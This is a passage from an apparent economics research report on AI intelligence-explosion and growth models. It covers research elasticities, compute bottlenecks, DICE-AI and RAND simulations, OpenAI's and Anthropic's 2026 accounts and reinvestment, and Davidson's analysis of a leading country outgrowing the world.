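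| Elasticity | What is known |
|---|---|
| Revenue or GDP to capability | Revenue has grown about threefold a year, but nobody has separated the effect of better models |
| Capability to training compute | About 4.5 ECI points per doubling |
| Capability to data | AI companies publish almost nothing about their spending on data |
| Algorithmic improvement to experimental compute | Existing estimates conflict |
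| Algorithmic improvement to inference compute | No spending data |

The last elasticity may fall quickly as spending rises. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

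Company accounts could help estimate the research elasticities. If a firm divides its research budget efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026) judge that companies could track their distribution of compute, the capital share of research spending and researcher headcount fairly easily. They suggest that governments collect some of these figures confidentially and perhaps combine them across the industry. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

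### Software on a fixed stock of chips

Revenue may matter less if software improves fast enough without new chips. A firm that reinvests has to earn the money, order the chips and wait for a data centre. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

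Existing chips could support a very large AI research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, a day. An AI system produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. If AI as good as an expert researcher cost no more to run than current systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

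They also estimate how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all the research and compute never became a bottleneck. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

That figure depends on favourable inputs. If efficiency initially triples each year, as in the calibration above, the tenfold speed-up takes almost two and a half years. The figure also assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress (a λ of 1.4), whereas the standard research equation limits λ to 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same overall returns to research, the speed-up takes a little over three years. This is still fast compared with building chip factories, but it leaves time for several rounds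 of reinvestment.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) holds the number of researchers and chips fixed and does not assume that AI already does all the research. The paper examines whether two things improve quickly enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. If only the share grows, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and if only the work per chip grows, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck.

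Each condition requires a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. A return of 1.07 means that doubling all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The input ranges merely cover the published evidence, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency has the lower return is more robust, as it holds in 80% of simulations.

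The estimate for the share of tasks is probably the less reliable of the two. It extrapolates to much longer projects from the lengths of only 96 tasks in METR's tests, the longest of which take a person about 16 hours. If the efficiency estimate is right, reinvesting revenue would help where the software loop is weakest, because new inference chips add AI researchers in the same way that greater efficiency does.

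### Research needs compute too

These estimates of a software explosion all omit the compute researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of it. They use data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how the firms' mix of researchers and compute changed as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

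Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute depends on how they model experiments. If only the total amount of research compute matters, the elasticity is 2.58, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for scarce compute. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, the elasticity is about zero, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. A software explosion would then be possible only if human researchers alone could produce one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

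Neither estimate is very reliable. They come from only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assume that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

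If experiments must grow with the largest models, revenue may not remove the bottleneck either. A firm that doubles both its research compute and its training compute can double the size of its experiments but not their number. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs equally. The firm would still gain from larger training runs through the indirect loop, but the part of the direct loop that runs through experiments would contribute nothing.

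Software may also need larger training runs before it pays off. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A,T) · T

Here, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. If the firm buys no more training compute, capability stops at T², however good the algorithms become. Doubling training compute raises that ceiling fourfold, so long-run capability growth depends on how quickly the firm can buy chips. Past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, but this may be because companies expected to keep scaling up and looked for methods that suited large runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

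### How long each round takes

In a model with a loop gain above 1, growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the model treats feedback as continuous, as Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In reality, each improved system takes time to build before it can contribute to the next one, and this delay is called the "generation time".

Suppose the first round takes a year and doubles capability, and each later round also doubles it but takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years. But if no round can take less than a month, the rounds last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then a month each. From then on, capability grows exponentially, by a factor of more than 4,000 a year. If the gain per round kept rising, growth would keep accelerating, but capability would still be finite at every date.

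Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months and replacing the machines that make chips can take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably soon run out of gains if the rest stayed the same. Parallel work also has limits, and Epoch AI notes that once the equations include these limits, historical growth rates are no longer enough to determine whether the loop explodes.

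Crossing the 15% threshold would therefore be only limited evidence of an explosion. An elasticity measured over a short period doesn't show what happens later, and Ord recommends also tracking how it changes and how far generation times can fall. For a loop that runs through revenue, the generation time includes selling the product and building the next data centre. Spending more can make each new data centre larger than the last, but it can't reduce construction time to zero.

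## Two models with more moderate growth: DICE-AI and RAND

DICE-AI and a model from the research organisation RAND produce slower growth than most of the models discussed so far, typically 2 to 6% a year. In both, the money for AI comes out of the economy's output. In DICE-AI, a planner decides how much to invest and adjusts the amount as AI's returns change. In the RAND model, a fixed share of output goes to compute, regardless of what that compute earns.

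### How AI investment enters DICE-AI

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) built DICE-AI to study how AI affects the climate. It extends DICE-2023, a standard model in which a planner divides world output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. In DICE-AI, the planner can also invest in AI capital and has the same aim as the planner in *GATE*.

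AI capital and a fixed 0.3% of the workforce produce AI output, which helps the rest of the economy in two ways. One is faster growth of general productivity, A:

growth of A = baseline growth + k·(y − y₀)·A^(−β)

Here y is AI output, k is a constant, and y₀ is what AI output would have been if AI investment had stayed at its 2020 level of 0.31% of world output. The other effect is automation, which raises capital's share of income from 30% towards a ceiling.

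### Why the investment rate falls and then rises

The two effects push the optimal investment rate in opposite directions over time. A productivity gain benefits every later year, which favors investing early. Ideas also get harder to find as productivity rises. With β at 3.1, the same AI output adds only 12% as much to growth once productivity has doubled. If this were AI's only effect, the optimal investment rate would keep falling.

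The benefits of automation come later. Automation makes output depend more on capital and less on labour, which raises output more when there is more capital per person, and capital per person grows throughout the century. This dependence on capital also increases only gradually, as AI output accumulates. If automation were AI's only effect, the optimal rate would generally rise. With both effects, it falls at first as the productivity motive weakens, then rises as automation becomes the stronger motive.

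Ye and colleagues run two scenarios. In one, "ICT-like" AI matters about as much as earlier information and communications technology did. In the other, "IR-like" AI matters as much as an industrial revolution. The growth rates below exclude climate damage. Without extra AI investment, growth per person would fall to 1.8% by 2100.

| | ICT-like AI | IR-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person in 2100 | 2.1% | 4.1% |
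| AI investment in 2100, weak climate policy | 3.3% of output | 5.1% of output |
| AI investment in 2100, warming kept below 2°C | 3.7% of output | 12.7% of output |
| Ceiling on capital's share of income | 34% | 40% |
| β | 3.1 | 2 |

In the ICT-like scenario with weak climate policy, the rate is about 2% in 2050, so most of the rise comes in the second half of the century. The climate rows also show that the planner reacts strongly to returns. Under weak climate policy, IR-like AI adds 0.8°C of warming by 2100. The damage makes AI capital less profitable, so the planner invests less than half as much in it as under the 2°C limit.

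### Large investment, small effect

The growth rates mostly follow from how the parameters were chosen. For the IR-like scenario, Ye and colleagues looked at three past industrial revolutions, in which growth rose 2.1- to 2.5-fold, and chose parameters that make AI raise growth by a similar factor. For the ICT-like scenario, they set the productivity effect to 0.265% over a decade, half of a central estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The 4.1% figure therefore illustrates an ordinary industrial revolution and isn't evidence that AI won't raise growth by more.

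The investment behind this growth is very large. The paper gives annual spending on emission cuts and the ratio of that spending to AI investment. Dividing the first by the second gives around $20 trillion of investment in IR-like AI in 2025. Because the published figures are heavily rounded, the true number could be anywhere from a tenth to a fifth of world output. *GATE* recommends nearly a quarter. The same calculation gives roughly $4 trillion for ICT-like AI.

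DICE-AI's planner, like GATE's, invests heavily in AI from the start, but gets much less in return, mainly because AI output rises by only 0.34% for each 1% of extra AI capital. Ye and colleagues base this exponent on labour's share of income in the ICT industries of the United States, the EU and China. In the IR-like scenario, that 0.34% eventually raises productivity by about 0.17% (0.34 divided by a β of 2), and output by about 0.3% once ordinary investment has caught up. Automation adds to this until capital's share reaches its ceiling. After that, the loop gain is about 0.3, far below the 1 that explosive growth requires. AI doesn't improve AI in this model either, because the AI sector's own technology advances at a preset rate.

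### Agent World and Tool World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two deliberately extreme futures for an advanced economy. In Agent World, AI systems can completely replace workers and researchers, and firms can add more AI systems by buying compute. In Tool World, AI's only effect is to make each human researcher 10 to 90% more productive.

Agent World's output is

Y = K^0.35 · [A·(H + ω·N)]^0.65

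where K is ordinary capital, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do, between 1 and 10. The number of agents is proportional to the stock of compute C, which grows according to

dC/dt = s·Y/P − δ·C

The share of output spent on compute, s, is between 0.3% and 10% and stays constant within a simulation. Spending on compute therefore grows at the same rate as the economy, even if agents become more profitable. The price of compute, P, falls by 15% a year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much compute in 2045 as in 2025.

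Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, each unit of compute also supports more agents as the price falls. Sytsma calls this self-replication, but agents have no influence on it, because the price follows a preset path and determines the number of agents per unit of compute. At the strongest setting, this multiplies the number of agents by a further factor of up to 26.

Tool World has no reinvestment loop through compute, because the boost to human researchers is the same however much compute the economy has bought. The comparison is therefore largely between an economy with the loop and one without it.

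### What the 3.8 percentage points measure

Many of these parameters have little or no supporting evidence, so Sytsma ran a Monte Carlo analysis with 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045. In each simulation, both worlds start from the same point.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
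| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The headline figure of 3.8 percentage points is the average gap in annual growth between Agent World and Tool World. The median gap is 2.6 points, and in some simulations the gap exceeds 10 points. In 2% of simulations, Tool World grows slightly faster because agents are inefficient and compute is scarce. Compared with having no AI, annual growth is 4.0 points higher in Agent World and 0.2 points higher in Tool World.

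Sytsma also reports that Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045, but a few simulations with extreme growth pull this average up. A lead of 2.6 percentage points in annual growth compounds to about 1.7 times over 20 years, which is a better guide to the typical simulation.

The number of agents that a unit of compute can support explains more of the variation than any other parameter. At best, a year of human-level work takes about 100 days on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which roughly matches the estimate for the human brain that Erdil and Besiroglu used. At worst, it takes 1,000 times as long. The share of output spent on compute and the agents' skill at research also matter a good deal.

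Agent World's growth looks moderate partly because agents start out scarce and the simulation stops in 2045. Once agents greatly outnumber people, reinvesting output can expand every input to production, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, while compute keeps getting cheaper and agents also do research. In simulations where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, the economy grows at least 25 percentage points faster than in Tool World by 2045. Sytsma takes this as a sign that partial use of AI in research brings only a fraction of the benefit. That may be right, but the same compute also supplies AI workers, so simulations with many AI researchers also have many AI workers, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

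### Which assumptions hold growth down

The limit on automation largely determines DICE-AI's results. Even IR-like AI leaves people with at least 60% of income, however much the planner invests. For the ICT-like ceiling of 34%, Ye and colleagues cite a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in capital's share in advanced economies between 1980 and 2014. That rise is reasonable evidence about computers and industrial robots but weak evidence about machines that can do most cognitive work. No direct evidence supports the 40% ceiling for IR-like AI.

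AI still did little of the economy's work in 2026. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with tasks worth 14% of US labour income and that people used it in about a tenth of those cases, or 1.4% of the work. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites census data from the spring that put adoption below 10% in most industries, and gives licensing, liability and regulation as reasons, especially in health care. These figures support a slow start but are weak evidence of where automation will stop.

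Growth depends heavily on how fast automation proceeds. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does 30% of all work by 2030, including almost half of cognitive work, and US growth reaches 15% a year. In their mildest scenario, AI does 4% of the work and adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Their model can't produce a growth explosion driven by research, and it doesn't include a choice of how much to reinvest. Rapid automation is still enough to raise growth well above anything in DICE-AI.

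Poor substitution between AI and people, which Jones and Tonetti emphasize, doesn't explain the moderate growth in these two models. Agents in Agent World are perfect substitutes for workers, which speeds up growth, although Sytsma acknowledges that studies of existing AI mostly find it complements people. DICE-AI uses a Cobb–Douglas function, so it has no strong bottlenecks either. Weaker substitution would lower growth further in both models. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, but other estimates range from below to above 1.

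Diminishing returns to research slow growth in DICE-AI but hardly at all in the RAND model. The β of 3.1 in the ICT-like scenario comes from a study of the US economy by Bloom and co-authors, and Korinek and colleagues use it too. The β of 2 in the IR-like scenario is an assumption. Sytsma also cites the Bloom study, but the RAND equation implies a β of only about 0.5, which makes research far more productive than it would be with the economy-wide estimate of 3.1.

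Even when research has good returns, they take time to appear. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the extra research that AI funds would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%, but by only 0.6% by 2030. AI Frontiers found no upturn in US patents per researcher by May 2026, but this is only mild evidence against faster research, because patents appear long after the work behind them.

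The reinvestment rate matters more in the RAND model. The rate's lower limit of 0.3% roughly matches world spending on cloud computing at the end of 2024, about $360 billion a year, and the upper limit of 10% is a guess at what countries might spend in an all-out race. Keeping the share fixed probably understates growth in simulations where agents are cheap and productive, because investors would surely put more money into them. It probably overstates growth where agents are unproductive, because the economy keeps buying compute for them until 2045.

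## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts say about reinvestment

Most of the models either fix the reinvestment rate or calculate what it should be. The finances of OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of the actual rate. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue covered about 97% of Anthropic's costs but just under half of OpenAI's, and both firms were relying on investors to pay for further expansion. Compute can therefore grow much faster than earnings, but its growth can stall if investors stop funding it. The simulations leave out this possibility.

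### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its level a year earlier, and its adjusted operating margin was −109%, according to the press reports that Dina collects in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That margin implies an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on costs of $20.9 billion. Revenue covered 48% of costs, up from 40% in the second quarter, when revenue was $6.7 billion and the loss was $10.1 billion.

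"Adjusted" here means the figure excludes pay in the form of shares, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. Including it raises costs to $23.5 billion, of which revenue covered 43%. Paying staff in shares uses no cash that could have bought compute, but it is a cost to existing shareholders, and a business that needs to do it isn't yet covering its full costs from revenue. Whether to include it therefore depends on the question. The adjusted loss also differs from cash spent, because companies often record a cost in one quarter and pay it in another.

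Net losses are even less useful. Anthropic's net loss for the same quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of it came from the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its loss on paper therefore grew as investors valued the company more highly.

Between the second and third quarters, OpenAI's revenue grew by 49% and its adjusted costs by 24%. If both rates continued, revenue would catch up with costs after about a year, but it would have to reach around $50 billion a quarter to do so.

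### Compute as a share of revenue

Anthropic published its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. Its October filing showed $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure costs in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amendment added third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts compute spending in that quarter at nearly $10 billion.

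OpenAI is still private, and less is known about its compute spending. According to Epoch AI, its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. This implies about $17 billion in 2025 and an average of $12.5 billion a quarter in 2026. The other 2025 figures below come from audited accounts that reached the press, as cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

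| | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute as share of revenue | All costs | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | about $17bn | about 130% | $34.0bn | 38% |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | $10.0bn | $12.5bn (planned average) | about 125% | $20.9bn (adjusted) | 48% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3bn | $8.9bn | 55% | $17.0bn | 96% |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | nearly $10bn | about 59% | $17.5bn | 97% |

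The two firms' percentages are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. On OpenAI's method, Anthropic's revenue would be lower, and the share of it spent on compute would be higher. Using annualised revenue would distort the comparison further, because Epoch AI and others often calculate it by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of September, but $40 billion when calculated from the whole quarter.

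The compute share also differs from the reinvestment rate s in the one-owner equation, where the firm buys chips and keeps them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so each quarter's bill covers the use of every chip they run, including those that answer customers' requests. Strictly, only the compute used for research and training better models, plus any increase in the amount rented, is reinvestment. The compute share also leaves out researchers' pay, which s includes. The accounts don't separate these items, so s could be well below 59% for Anthropic.

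Comparing spending over time avoids part of the problem. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute spending rose by 382% in the year to the third quarter. Spending was therefore about $2.1 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, or 150% of revenue. Since then, quarterly revenue has grown by $15.6 billion and quarterly compute spending by about $7.9 billion, or about 51 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

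Anthropic's compute share fell from 150% to 59% within a year, while its compute spending nearly quintupled. A model with a fixed share, such as RAND's, would not reflect this fall or the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose compute share appears to have stayed above 100%.

### Customers' money and investors' money

Neither company has meaningful retained earnings. Anthropic has had only one profitable quarter in the last seven, the second quarter of 2026, when its operating profit was less than $1 billion. But its customers now pay for nearly all of its current spending, so it needs investors mainly to fund future expansion. OpenAI also needs them to fund its current operations.

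Investors have supplied Anthropic with far more than it has lost. It raised $65 billion in May 2026. In November it received $91.6 billion from its share listing and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced. The total of about $183 billion is five and a half times what customers paid the company in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027 and is raising money privately, with $11 billion completed by early November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). This amount almost exactly equals OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for one quarter. The reported target for the round is $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

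Some of these investors also sell the firms their compute. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in the company by 2023. Anthropic's May funding included $15 billion from large cloud companies, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic has also committed to spend $121.3 billion on cloud services from Google, another of its investors. Its private sale in November probably raised more money from companies that sell it compute, because the shares sold were non-voting, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of such shares as mainly "strategic business partners".

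When a cloud company invests in an AI developer and gets the money back as rent, the cloud company's other businesses, such as advertising or retail, are paying for the chips. This makes it harder to tell whether data centres are profitable. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that new AI data centres recover their cost quickly at current prices and rates of use. This estimate may be right for the data centres' owners, but some of their customers pay rent with investors' money. If OpenAI had to pay all its bills from revenue, it could afford less than half of what it now buys, and the price of renting chips would probably fall.

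Some money also leaves the reinvestment loop before it reaches the chip factory. Carpinelli and colleagues describe hardware supply as a set of oligopolies with high profit margins. A dollar that an AI developer spends on compute therefore includes profit for the cloud company, the chip designer and the manufacturer, and each decides separately how much to invest in new capacity. The one-owner equation leaves out these losses because it treats the firms as one.

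### When investors stop paying

Outside money adds a term F to the one-owner equation:

dK/dt = s·p·K + F − δ·K

The firm in the original example had $10 billion of chips and grew by 30% a year. If investors give it $6 billion in the first year, it grows by 90%, to $19 billion. Suppose they then stop. With θ at 1, growth returns to 30%. With θ at 0.5, it drops to 14%, because the extra chips have used up the best opportunities. With θ at 1.2, it falls only to 38%.

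So a burst of investment has a lasting effect on growth only if θ is above 1. In that case it may also decide whether the firm grows at all, by carrying it past the critical size below which it would shrink. (Investors can also keep a firm level with a more profitable rival, at least for a time.)

The simulations cannot represent investors who leave. In Davidson's model, investors never lose interest once they have woken up, and GATE and the RAND model have no separate investors.

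If OpenAI suddenly lost outside funding, it would have to cut its adjusted costs by 52%. If all the cuts fell on compute, and its compute bill is near the planned average, it would lose almost nine-tenths of its computing power. This is an extreme case, because OpenAI presumably still has cash from earlier fundraising and could raise prices or dismiss staff.

Anthropic could continue for much longer. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, which the November share sales raised to about $264 billion, before any spending since then. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion of this is due by September 2027, $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The first year's payments are about 75% higher than Anthropic's current compute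 spending, which means much of its compute growth in 2027 is already under contract. Its compute would probably keep growing for a while even if investors lost confidence now.

These contracts also make the reinvestment rate depend on revenue in a way the equations don't capture. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, and the $69.8 billion in payments would take 103% of it. If revenue doubled, the payments would take 51%, and if it halved, 206%. In the models with a constant s, spending on compute falls as soon as income does. Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that Anthropic can't easily get out of its commitments, but its customers can leave at any time. A fall in demand would reduce spending on research and salaries before it reduced spending on compute.

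### What an extra unit of compute earns

Estimates of θ, the elasticity of revenue to compute, depend on which figures from the accounts are used. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 12.3-fold and its compute spending 4.8-fold, which gives a θ of about 1.6. From the average quarter in the first half of 2026 to the third quarter, both roughly doubled, with compute spending growing slightly more, which gives a θ of about 0.9. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled over a year in which it planned to triple its compute spending, so its θ is just under 1. Taken literally, these estimates would put the two firms in different growth regimes, and Anthropic's regime would depend on the months chosen.

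As with Friar's figures, none of them isolates the effect of compute. Suppose the true θ is 0.5, so that quadrupling compute only doubles revenue, and that better algorithms double revenue again in the same period. Revenue then quadruples along with compute, and anyone who compared the two totals would put θ at 1. The firm would look capable of steady exponential growth, but its growth would fade without better algorithms.

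Serving more customers takes more chips, so compute spending rises with sales even if extra capacity attracts no customers. Optimistic investors can also raise both compute spending and sales by funding chips and the price cuts that bring in customers. A firm's sales also depend on its rivals. In the second quarter Anthropic overtook OpenAI on quarterly revenue for the first time, and in the third OpenAI grew slightly faster, helped by new models and lower prices.

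In the filing, Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that existing customers spend nine times as much as they did a year ago. Most of its growth therefore comes from existing customers, who may have spent more because the models improved, because Anthropic had more capacity to sell, or because their staff gradually learned what AI was good for.

The best evidence on the value of extra compute may be what Anthropic was willing to pay for it. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on short-term contracts that cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. A company does that only if it expects the last chips it rents to earn at least their higher price, now or through a better model later. This suggests that extra compute was still valuable to Anthropic in mid-2026, though it is evidence only of what its managers expected.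 The higher prices also mean that compute spending grew faster than compute itself, so θ measured against actual computing power would be somewhat higher than the figures above.

A better estimate of how compute affects revenue would need compute that changed for reasons unrelated to demand. For example, if a faulty electrical transformer delayed a data centre's opening by six months, the firm could compare its sales with what it had forecast. The company data that Cunningham and colleagues most want published would not settle this question, because they concern algorithmic progress, the make-up of research budgets and AI's contribution to research. The link from compute to revenue may therefore remain the least understood part of the loop even if companies become more open.

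### Actual investment and GATE's

Even with this outside money, the world invests a small fraction of the optimal level in GATE. The United States produces roughly a quarter of GWP, so the 1.4% of its output that went into AI data centres and equipment in early 2026 is about 0.35% of GWP. Carpinelli and colleagues report that most estimates place half of the world's data centre capacity in the United States. If spending is divided in the same way, the world total is about 0.7% of GWP. The 2025 figure was probably lower.

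GATE's figures also include research, but this makes little difference. OpenAI's and Anthropic's total costs are about $150 billion a year combined, or 0.15% of GWP, and most of that is rent for data centres already counted in the 0.7%.

| | AI investment as a share of GWP | Multiple of the actual level |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, early 2026 (rough estimate) | 0.7% | 1 |
| GATE, lower figure from its announcement | 10% | 14 |
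| GATE, with uncertainty and imperfect capture of research gains | 15% | 21 |
| GATE, default | 24% | 34 |

If actual investment doubled every year, it would reach 10% in about four years. The error may therefore be partly in timing, because GATE's planner immediately starts spending on a payoff that real investors may still be waiting to see.

### Too little investment, or a bad model?

Anthropic's short-term contracts give some support to the view that the world invests too little in AI. If Anthropic had ordered more compute a year or two earlier, it would have paid less for it. But even if short-term compute costs twice as much as long-term compute, the mistake cost Anthropic $2.5 billion in the quarter, which is far too little to justify trillions of dollars of investment.

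Potlogea and Ho gave investors' reluctance to depart from the norm as one reason for the gap. That explanation looked more convincing in 2025 than it does now, because investors have just put $117.6 billion into a company that warned in its prospectus that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". If AI developers are short of money, it isn't because of this reluctance.

Uncertainty probably explains more. A real firm has to worry not only about the limits of automation but also about losing customers to a competitor while it still owes money for chips. Many of the customers who leave Anthropic will go to a rival, so this risk is much greater for each firm than for the industry. GATE's planner owns the whole industry, so it doesn't face this risk. Firms may therefore hold back on investment even when total demand for AI is fairly certain.

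Investors also can't capture all the gains. GATE's planner requires a 34% return when consumption is growing by 20% a year. At that rate, the $25 trillion investment for 2025 would have to earn $8.5 trillion a year before replacing any worn-out chips, which is about a sixth of what the world's workers earn. If competition passed more than five-sixths of the value of fully automated labour on to customers, investors would lose money, though the investment could still be worthwhile for society.

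Anthropic says price reductions and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue. Price competition reduces the return on chips as well as on research, so GATE's add-on, which covers only research, probably understates its effect.

Bringing investment down from 24% of GWP to 0.7% would still take a very large loss of returns. The two add-ons that Epoch AI built for this purpose close less than half of the gap. The simplest explanation for most of the remainder is that GATE is wrong about how quickly the world can turn output into useful AI, or about how soon that AI could do most work. The accounts don't rule out that investors are underspending by a factor of two or three, but a factor of 20 or 30 would be hard to reconcile with how readily they have funded Anthropic.

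If underinvestment were the main problem, AI developers' revenue should keep growing faster than their compute costs, since each dollar of compute would earn more than it needed to. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern over the year to September 2026. Since the first half of 2026, however, its compute costs have risen from 55% to about 59% of revenue. The premium on short-term contracts could account for all of that rise. If so, the share should fall again as cheaper long-term capacity comes into use.

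## Davidson's case of one country or company outgrowing the world

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow until it produces more than 99% of world output, without attacking anyone. He thinks it probably could, but only with a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He considers it unlikely, though "strikingly plausible", that a single company could do the same.

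### A 20% lead under explosive growth

Davidson's argument applies when growth speeds up with size, which he expects once AI can do physical as well as mental work (the feedback-network model gives conditions for this). For an economy that neither trades with others nor copies them, he uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. In the table, k is 0.1, and initial output is 1.2 for the leader and 1 for the follower. Growth rates are continuous annual rates.

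| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth | Follower's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 12% | 10% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 30% | 20% |
| 8 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 300% | 50% |
| 8.3 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 | 3,000% | 59% |

The leader's output becomes infinite after eight years and four months, and the follower's after ten years. The follower always reaches a given level of output 20 months after the leader, so its lag in time never grows. But the leader's output is only 20% higher than the follower's at the start, and 51 times as high near the end.

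In a similar example from Davidson, a country that is 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, that lead is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. A shorter lead requires much faster growth to produce a similar gap. With a lead of 20 months, the leader in the table doesn't reach 99% of the two countries' combined output until it is doubling about every four days.

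Now suppose that the two countries trade freely and share every invention, so that growth depends on their pooled output. Both then grow at a rate of k times total output, which is 22% at the start. After four years the leader produces 10 and the follower 8.3, so the leader's output is still 1.2 times the follower's. Alone, they would have produced only 2.3 and 1.7. Total output also explodes sooner than it would if they grew separately.

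Real countries share some of their technology. If each country's growth depends on its own output plus a fraction of the other's, the ratio still rises whenever that fraction is below 1, but it can rise extremely slowly. The table shows how much the follower grows before the leader becomes twice its size.

| Fraction of the other country's output that counts | Follower's growth before the ratio reaches 2 |
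|---|---|
| 0% | 3-fold |
| 50% | 45-fold |
| 75% | about 10,000-fold |
| 90% | about 100 billion-fold |

With 90% sharing, growth would almost certainly hit physical limits long before the lead mattered, so the follower doesn't need to copy everything to stay competitive.

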